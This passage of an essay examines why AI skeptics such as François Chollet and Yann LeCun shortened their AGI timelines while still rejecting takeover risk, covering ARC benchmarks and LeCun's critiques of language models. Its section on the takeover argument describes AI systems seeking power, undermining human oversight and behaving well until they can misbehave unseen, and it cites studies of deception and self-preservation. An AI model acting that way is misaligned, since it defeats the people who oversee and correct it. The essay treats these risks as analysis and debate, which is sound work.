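# Skeptics who shortened their AGI timelines and still reject AI takeover risk

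## When human-level AI arrives and whether it would take control

In the second half of the 2010s, several well-known AI researchers and technology writers held that machines as capable as people were many decades away, or that the idea was muddled, and that nobody needed to fear losing control to them. In the few years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of these skeptics shortened their estimates considerably. François Chollet, a software engineer known for designing puzzle tests for AI, came to expect such machines around 2030. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, cut his estimate from decades to about one decade. Neither came to believe that the machines would take over.

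A skeptic can come to expect human-level AI sooner and still doubt that it would take control, because when it arrives and what it does afterwards are separate questions. The combination looks odd at first because a large part of the case for ignoring the danger had been that human-level AI was far off.

### The terms

Human-level AI means AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of mental work a person can, but there is no agreed test for it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found people using the phrase in several ways when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the most detailed statements of the case for worry. Some mean a single system that is in a general way as intelligent as a human, or one that can do anything a given human can, though they tend not to specify which human. Others mean a level of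 automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a near-synonym and even looser. Carlsmith noted that it sometimes means only "you know, the big AI thing; real AI; the special sauce." Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that she prefers "human-level AI" because, though vague, it at least prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

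Estimates of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, counts a system as AGI only if it has every cognitive ability humans have, including the creativity of great scientists and artists. In January 2026 he said this was five to ten years away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that we are already beginning to slip past AGI. Kahn (2026) reported both positions in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, and they differ partly because the two men define AGI differently. People in the field call such estimates timelines. Most arguments over timelines are now about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which learn mainly by predicting text.

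Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced that phrase in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make." History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the passage.

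A takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes. People could go extinct or survive, and the takeover could involve many AI systems rather than one. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. Policy documents more often use the broader term "loss of control." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they no longer control the outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could also lose control through enough disruption, even if no AI gains it. The skeptics reject the risk of an active loss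 of control that nobody can reverse.

### The argument for takeover risk

Carlsmith laid out the argument in six premises. With some loss of detail it fits into five steps:

1. People build human-level AI.
2. At least some of these systems act on goals: they make plans and carry them out.
3. Some of those goals differ from what people want.
4. The systems gain the means to prevail over people who try to stop them.
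5. People fail to correct the problem in time.

Only step 1 is about dates. Carlsmith used 2070 as a horizon because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long, and he wrote that the main arguments do not require the systems to arrive within any particular period. He gave step 1 a 65% chance of coming true by then and the whole argument about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Step 1 also requires less than human-level AI. A system would qualify if it beat the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, and could also plan and understand what power would do for it.

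Step 2 does not require AI systems to be conscious or malicious. Carlsmith illustrates planning with a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco, who uses a picture of the world to choose actions that lead to a wanted result. Companies have good reason to build systems that plan this way, because much useful work consists of such planning. But they might not have to, since translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require it. Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that the incentives to build planning systems would turn out weak.

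Researchers have produced step 3 on a small scale. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, they trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This failure is far from a struggle for control, and most writers connect the two through instrumental convergence, the thesis that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable planner has a reason to acquire them whatever its final goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that the leading defenses of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the argument for takeover. Someone who accepts that objection can expect human-level AI next year and still think the argument fails.

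Carlsmith himself considers step 4 far from automatic. A system seeking power would need computers, money, a way to hide its actions, and people or robots to do physical work. Outperforming governments and companies that have their own AI is also harder than outperforming the best individual expert. An intelligence explosion would help such a system and leave people less time to react, but his version of the argument doesn't require one.

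Some precedents gave him reason to hope for correction. Accidents at nuclear plants led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. Smaller AI disasters might likewise lead to recalls, laws and treaties. But they might not if AI progress outruns the institutions meant to respond, competitors skip costly precautions, or the systems behave well until they can misbehave without getting caught.

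Experiments have settled little of this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible," a grade for the quality of the evidence and explicitly not a probability. The evidence was weak mostly because the test conditions were artificial, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The studies tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, so results for newer models could differ. Three of the paper's six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so the modest grade is hard to attribute to a skeptic's bias.

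### Overpopulation on Mars

Before ChatGPT, the public debate seldom got past the question of whether advanced AI would arrive soon. Toner recalls that people with short timelines wanted to start preparing right away, because the preparations could take decades. Their opponents replied that there was no sign of very advanced AI arriving within, say, thirty years, and that everyone should focus on bias, surveillance and poor labor conditions instead. She thinks the disagreement was perfectly sensible. The burden of proof was on the people who expected advanced AI soon. One 2016 post, for example, used 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

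The skeptics' most famous line comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overcrowding might be a pressing issue there in some hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him at a conference a year later: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." The Future of Life Institute reported that he used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars at a symposium on machine learning and society. In a Stanford talk that Lynch (2017) wrote up, he said there was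 "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years if it happened at all.

That last remark combines two claims, that the danger is far off and that the people who fear it have confused intelligence with sentience or malice. Others made both claims too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years" and traced the worry to "a fundamental error," mistaking progress in one aspect of AI for progress toward "sentient volitional intelligence." In 2017 Chollet published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published one against the idea of superhuman AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker followed in 2018, and LeCun, with the neuroscientist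 Anthony Zador, in 2019.

Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars works only if human-level AI is far off. He said himself that overpopulation there could one day be serious, so anyone who now expects human-level AI within ten years has to give the comparison up. The charge of confusion does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, so a shorter timeline does not by itself refute it. But Ng and Brooks's version of the charge misses the argument, because the five steps require plans and goals, not sentience or malice. A skeptic who has shortened his timeline needs better reasons than theirs to keep dismissing takeover.

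### Where AI stands, and whose views to compare

As of December 2026, AI can do things that would have sounded fanciful at the time of Ng's interview. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the evaluation group METR's tests of public models on more ordinary work, mostly software. The best models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. How well such tests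 predict everyday usefulness is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, and finds that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

Timelines shortened over these years, though not smoothly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) described one swing that began with OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Enthusiasm faded when skill at mathematics and code failed to spread to messier jobs such as booking a flight. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031 at the beginning of 2025 and in November 2033 a year later. Some estimates then moved sharply earlier in 2026. In November, Lifland,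 Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI researcher good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team would probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of this happening before 2029. By Wiblin's account, even the longtime doubters LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had come down from decades to about ten years. Timelines now considered long would have been considered bold in 2016.

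Seven people who have spoken publicly about both when AGI will arrive and whether it would take control show that expecting it sooner doesn't always mean fearing a takeover. Chollet, LeCun and Kelly were on record as skeptics in the 2010s and still reject the takeover story. Chollet clearly shortened his timeline. LeCun shortened his but later sounded more distant again, and only a close reading of Kelly's own essays can establish how far he moved. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and the economist Tyler Cowen think AGI is already here, and they also doubt that it will take over. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, shortened their timelines too, but became alarmed. These seven are all prominent men with large audiences rather than a random sample, so their cases can't show how common each combination of views is among AI researchers.

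## François Chollet: from ten years away to AGI around 2030

In 2024 Chollet said AGI was "ten years-ish" away, which means about 2034. In August 2025 he said "five-ish," which means about 2030. In an interview released on March 27, 2026 by Lightcone (2026), the podcast of the startup investor Y Combinator, he said 2030 or the early 2030s, and one segment was headed "AGI by 2030?" Nearly all of the change therefore came between 2024 and August 2025, and the March estimate is, if anything, slightly later than the August one.

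Chollet shortened his timeline again in September 2026, after OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of his puzzle tests. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site The Decoder, reports that he brought his AGI forecast forward but gives no new year. His own comments, from a post on the launch that a commenter quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by the user intenex, were about the test. When it came out in March, people asked him how long the best models would need to max it out, and he said about a year. It took six months, "about 2x faster than I anticipated." His last estimate that includes a year is therefore still 2030 or the early 2030s.

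Chollet kept the same definition of intelligence, but he shortened his timeline because machines began to do something that, by that definition, they had not done before.

### Skill and intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also introduced the first ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison has to account for what each system started with, how much it practiced and how different the new task is from anything it practiced. By this definition, a child who plays passable chess after one afternoon may be more intelligent than a program that plays superbly after millions of games, even though the program is more skilled.

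He defended this view in June 2024 against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. He said general intelligence is the ability to master any task quickly from very little data, rather than skill at one task extended to many, because the number of possible tasks is endless. People need this ability because their world keeps changing, whereas many insects live in surroundings predictable enough for the responses evolution built into their nervous systems to work.

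On the day of that interview, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a million-dollar prize for solving the puzzles. The prize grew into a foundation, ARC Prize, which uses a shorter version of the definition. Its September 2026 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

This definition is about learning, so AI could do most jobs before Chollet would call it AGI. Patel asked him whether AI would still be memorizing if it had replaced all remote workers and was producing trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said it could be, as long as the work didn't change: "Automation is not the same as intelligence." The systems Carlsmith had in mind in step 1 of the takeover argument could also arrive before anything Chollet would call AGI. Chollet could reply that people trying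 to stop a machine will keep changing their tactics, and that memorization is no use against opponents who do that. If he is right, those systems and AGI would arrive at close to the same time.

### Curves and programs

His doubts about LLMs came from the way they learn. Training a neural network means adjusting a huge number of internal settings until its outputs fit the examples, much like drawing a smooth curve through points on a graph. The curve gives good estimates between the points but is unreliable far from them. More data adds points, so the curve covers a wider range and the model becomes useful for more things, but Chollet told Patel that this does not increase its intelligence "one bit." He called LLMs "interpolative memories." Chollet also compared an LLM to a database of millions of small programs, and a prompt to a search query, in a 2023 post that the programmer Simon Willison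 saved on his blog.

His example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of three turns CAT into FDW. A shift of nine turns it into LJC, and anyone who understands the first can do the second, because the procedure is the same. According to Chollet, LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which turn up often in examples online, and failed at nine. They had stored particular cases of the method without the general rule. (He was describing the models of mid-2024.)

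The alternative is program synthesis, or searching for a short program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. A correct program for the cipher works as well for a shift of nine as for a shift of three. But with 100 basic operations to choose from, there are ten billion possible programs five operations long, and a blind search soon becomes hopeless. Chollet wants to combine the two methods, as the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* explains. A neural network would suggest where to look, and the search would find the exact program. He thinks mathematicians do something similar when they search for a proof step by step, guided by their memory of the shape of earlier proofs.

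Patel did not accept that LLMs rely only on memory. He cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet replied that he "would assume" the model had found a template in its training data and reused it. Patel complained that whenever models dealt with novelty, Chollet called it interpolation. Chollet may have been right about Gemini, but he could explain any success the same way, so he needed to test models on tasks that he knew were new to them.

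### How an ARC puzzle works

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) was his attempt to supply them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, with an input and its output in each pair. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new input.

A puzzle of this type might give three example inputs, each a black grid with a blue square on the left edge, another on the right edge in the same row, and some red rectangles scattered in between. In each output, a blue line joins the two squares, and every rectangle it runs through has turned blue while the others stay red. The test input has two pairs of blue squares, on the top and bottom edges, so the answer is two vertical lines, with every rectangle they hit recolored. None of the examples contained a vertical line or a second pair, but most people will see that this makes no difference, because the rule is about joining squares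 and touching rectangles. A solver that has only learned to "color in the row" will get the answer wrong.

Solving it requires only Chollet's "core knowledge," such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which he says any four- or five-year-old has. He told Patel that average people scored about 85%. Patel pointed out that these people were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, and may not be average.

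By Chollet's account, LLMs used in the ordinary way scored 1% or 2% on ARC. The best LLM-based entry at the time, a small model from Jack Cole, reached 35%. Cole had trained it on millions of computer-generated puzzles in the ARC style, which is practice that children don't need. But Chollet thought it mattered more that, for every test puzzle, Cole's system briefly retrained a copy of the model on that puzzle's examples before answering.

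This is one form of test-time adaptation, in which a model searches, reasons or adjusts itself while it works on a new problem. Ordinary LLMs in 2024 did little of this. Their parameters were fixed, and they relied on what they had learned in training. Patel said that people who believed in scaling agreed that something like this was needed, but expected it to be fairly straightforward to add to a big enough model. Chollet disagreed strongly: "It's not a straightforward thing. It is everything."

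Patel also asked Chollet whether we would be on track for AGI if a model scored 80% on ARC within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, though he doubted that it would happen so soon. He added that nobody should have trained the model on material meant to anticipate the test, because with hundreds of millions of machine-made variations, brute force could get a high score without any intelligence.

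### The o3 result

It happened six months later, on December 20, 2024, when Chollet announced that OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of ARC puzzles that OpenAI had not published or trained on, within the test's $10,000 limit on computing costs. A version using 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%. Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

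This result moved him when bigger models had not. In the same statement, he noted that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, even as companies made their models vastly larger. The Decoder later reported his observation that even GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's largest models, had barely improved on the puzzles. A reasoning model like o3 can propose a rule, check it against the examples and drop it if it fails, all before it answers. Letting a model work on the problem this way added at least seventy percentage points, which strongly supported his long-standing claim that adaptation was the missing ingredient.

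Chollet acknowledged in his statement that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC training puzzles, which might disqualify the score on a strict reading of his condition. The version under the cost limit also fell short of 80%. He did not dismiss the result on either ground, but he kept his claims about it modest. In January 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that the original ARC was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but it revealed little about how close the system was to a person.

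Later tests of o3 supported the caution. In April 2025, days after OpenAI released the model, ARC Prize reported that it scored 41% on the original puzzles with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it scored no more than 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, quotes these figures.

In the 2024 argument, Chollet correctly identified what LLMs lacked, and the optimists Patel spoke for were right that companies could add it quickly. Chollet had underestimated the speed. Correcting that mistake brings his date forward without changing his theory, which is consistent with his later statements. Months after shortening his estimate to five years, Chollet (2025) still held in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization."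 He has not withdrawn his view that LLMs on their own are an off-ramp on the way to AGI.

### Two harder tests

By the time of that talk, he had already replaced the original puzzles once, with ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format but used rules that are harder to combine. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that LLMs without added reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems only single digits, while each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. Little more than a year later, scores were much higher. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

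ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the aim. An AI system has to try things, work out what its moves do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1% at launch.

That figure reflects efficiency as well as success. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the test divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. If a person takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 100 gets 1%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 10 gets 100%. A model could therefore have slowly finished every level at launch and still scored about as badly as one that finished almost none. The formula also makes late progress look sudden, since going from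 twice the human number of actions to the human number quadruples the score. A critic who posts as scaling01 accused ARC Prize of designing the method to produce low scores.

The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal setup, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The adapted harness uses features of the company's own service to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

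| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported the two standard scores from November, GPT-6.2 Astra's in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's list gives Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, but the score must come from an adapted run, because Fable scored 79% on the standard setup. The estimate for Sol comes from the scorecard at the Astra launch, as quoted by intenex.

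Many early reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison, including in TNW's own coverage. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge jump in two months.

### What the new scores do to his theory

Chollet objects to harnesses, the special prompts and tricks that engineers wrap around a model to get it through a test. He told his critics that the engineers have then done the clever part themselves, and that a real AGI would need no person in the loop. This is a fair complaint about software written for particular games. It is a weaker objection to the adapter, which contains no hints about the games and mostly lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as human players can. ARC Prize now publishes both numbers.

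TNW noted that in ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none. This is compatible with the idea that thinking at test time is what counts, because the model was still learning each game as it played, by making moves and keeping a record of what happened. Memory across moves seems to have mattered more here than long deliberation before each one.

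The way Astra solved the games fits Chollet's views fairly well. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. This looks a lot like writing a small program on the spot, which Chollet had said LLMs could hardly do. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He also said that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

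Astra's results support his dismissal of scale less well. The model also came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialized chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If very large training runs produce models that adapt better, size and adaptation are not opposed in the way he described to Patel. The published scores can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

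They also don't settle whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but it cost far more to run. Chollet put the cost at about $360 a game, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), while ARC Prize calculated that the electricity a human brain uses on one game costs less than a tenth of a cent. Chollet's 2019 definition also discounts skill gained through practice, so it matters how much practice on similar games went into the training. In February 2026, in another post that appeared in the Hacker News discussion, he warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted the new test directly, "like they did for ARC-2."

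### A fair method or a moving target

At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." ARC Prize published its results the same day, after Chollet had reviewed a draft, and wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." Models had already beaten three versions of the test, so this could look like a refusal to concede. The user intenex argued that the result was "effectively" AGI because a model had passed the most famous test of progress towards AGI, even after its makers had repeatedly made it harder.

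Chollet answers that the tests were meant to find what he and his colleagues call the residual gap, the things that ordinary people find easy and AI does not, and were never meant to mark the arrival of AGI. When AI closes one gap, they look for the next. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," the team wrote in 2025 when it previewed the third version, in a passage quoted by The Decoder. On this view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with such a test any more. He can also point to the summary of his talk in *ARC-AGI-2 Overview With François Chollet* (2025), which already included the warning that a high score does not make a system AGI. ARC Prize repeated the warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3.

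This is a good way to find out what AI can't yet do, and the scores support that. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. The games evidently require something that the grid puzzles did not, even allowing for the harsh scoring.

This method is much weaker as a way of telling when AGI has arrived. A failed test shows that a gap exists, but a passed one shows only that the testers need a new test, and they could run out of ideas because their imagination is limited. The method could also err in the other direction. A system might outdo people at science, business and war but fail a puzzle that children can solve, and by this standard it would not be AGI. ARC Prize concedes that ARC-AGI-3 itself is narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world.

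Chollet risked being wrong in 2024 when he said what a specific score on the original puzzles would mean, and he shortened his timeline after o3 reached that score. ARC-AGI-3 was released with the caveat that even a perfect score would not be conclusive, so no result on it could have proved him wrong in the same way. The speed of progress did count against him, as he acknowledged.

The series may be most useful as a measure of how quickly AI systems master new tests. The original puzzles lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one, and ARC-AGI-3 six months. Some of that acceleration reflects the tests' fame, since labs now aim at them. Even so, Chollet has revised his forecasts on this sort of evidence before. He plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. For the tests after ARC-AGI-3, his foundation is exploring how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement,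 whose runaway form he has rejected since 2017.

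## Yann LeCun: from decades to within a decade, and more distant again

Chollet shortened his timeline because a system built on a language model did something he had thought such systems could not do. LeCun has made no comparable concession. He agrees with Chollet that language models alone will not lead to human-level AI, and when he spoke of it arriving within a decade, he expected it to come from a different kind of system, which he is trying to build.

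His statements don't all refer to the same thing, so the table gives the subject of each.

| Date | Subject | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Human-level AI | Decades away, in Wiblin's summary |
| December 2023 | AGI | "clearly not in the next 5 years" |
| Late 2024 | Human-level AI | "quite possibly within a decade," close to Altman and Hassabis |
| July 2025 | Human-level AI | On a good path in five years at the earliest; could be ten, "probably more" |
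| February 2026 | Superintelligence | "Possibly not" in his lifetime |
| April 2026 | Human-level AI | At best "on a good path" within five years |
| May 2026 | Human-level AI | Not "for quite a while" |
| July 2026 | The term AGI | "The G in AGI is nonsense" |

The starting point is the weakest part of this record, because "decades" is Wiblin's description of LeCun's old position, not a forecast in LeCun's own words. DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) quotes a December 2023 remark from his LinkedIn page, but the remark only rules out some timelines and is consistent with an estimate of either six or sixty years.

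LeCun's late 2024 statement is the clearest sign that he had shortened his timeline, but he did not do so because he thought more highly of chatbots. In October 2024 he told an audience at Columbia University that existing systems "don't understand the world as well as a housecat," as Currin (2024) reported in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*.

The July 2025 entry comes from LeCun's onstage interview with Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) describes him as optimistic about human-level AI in five to ten years, but he is more guarded in the transcript on the same page. He said machines that match or surpass people in nearly all domains might arrive "possibly within the next decade." Five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path," and he thought the true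 figure was "probably more because it's almost always harder than we think."

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun said much the same thing nine months later. He said that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence." If he had been holding to a fixed date, his minimum would have shrunk to a little over four years by then. He also no longer mentioned that human-level AI might arrive within a decade.

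LeCun's February remark is harder to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) quotes his answer at a summit in India, "Possibly not in mine." He was 65. In the 2025 interview he had spoken of "human-level AI or artificial superintelligence, if you want to call it this way," as if the two were interchangeable. If he still used the terms that way, his timeline had lengthened considerably in seven months. But Altman had just suggested that early versions of superintelligence could emerge within a few years, so LeCun was more likely talking about machines far more capable than people, which would make his two statements compatible.

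LeCun's dislike of the term AGI adds to the confusion. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he said that human intelligence is specialized for abilities that evolution favored, and that a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. On this view, a machine with all human capabilities would be human-level without being general. His statement that "The G in AGI is nonsense" is therefore a complaint about the term and has no bearing on when he expects human-level AI. He told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day equal people in every domain.

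Even the May statement is less clear than it looks. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* quotes him as saying that "this" would not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while," but "this" seems to mean today's tools, and he has always said that about them.

LeCun's timeline therefore shortened from 2023 to the middle of 2025, though more clearly at the early end of his range than in the middle. In 2026 he did not announce a later date, but he stressed the obstacles and left out the optimistic case. His view of takeover did not change with his dates. He rated serious harm from AI as extremely unlikely in July 2025, and in October 2026 he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

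### What he thinks language models lack

In the 2025 interview, LeCun said LLMs fall short of what intelligence requires in four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory (keeping what one has learned from one occasion to the next), reasoning, and planning. In the Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he added that planning may have to be hierarchical, with large goals broken down into smaller ones.

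LeCun's complaint about reasoning starts from how an LLM produces text. The model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, so every token takes the same amount of computation. If someone asks for a yes or no, the model can do no more work on a hard question than on an easy one. People think longer about hard questions, and they do much of it without words, by imagining a situation and the results of various actions.

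The reasoning models that impressed Chollet get around part of this, since they can use more computation on a harder problem by taking more steps. LeCun told Manyika that systems that generate many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs" and use a "very primitive form" of search. He wants the search to run over abstract representations of a situation instead of strings of words. He also told Thompson that something will reach human-level intelligence, but "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore." This makes his claim harder to disprove but less informative, because if OpenAI adds search and memory to a chatbot and the result can do everything a person can, he can say that it is no longer an LLM.

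LeCun's better examples come from the physical world. At a computer vision conference in September 2026, he pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher the first time anyone asks, and that no robot can. He added that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of recorded driving have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Cars that come close, he said, depend on a lot of hand-built engineering. These examples appear in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the speech. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes similar evidence from a 2024 experiment, in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when asked for a detour, which suggests that it had no usable map of the city.

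LeCun supports the point with a calculation he has repeated for years. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, roughly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second to the brain, one byte for each of two million fibers, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. In the version he gave in November 2026, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun rounded both figures to 100 terabytes and concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

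The two totals are about equal, so the calculation shows at most that a child gets a different kind of data, not that language models have too little. Bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone can learn. A child looking at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little, whereas text is a compressed record of what people thought worth writing down. In his own research, LeCun assumes that a system should throw away most visual detail. Children who are blind from birth also grow up to be fully intelligent, though they still have touch and hearing, which he counts as contact with reality too. The comparison works better as an argument about efficiency, because a child learns to handle cups, stairs and other people from this amount of data, while robots given much more do not.

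### Do errors compound?

His most mathematical objection concerns the way LLMs write one token after another, with each depending on those before it. Suppose that every token has a probability *e* of being a mistake that takes the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

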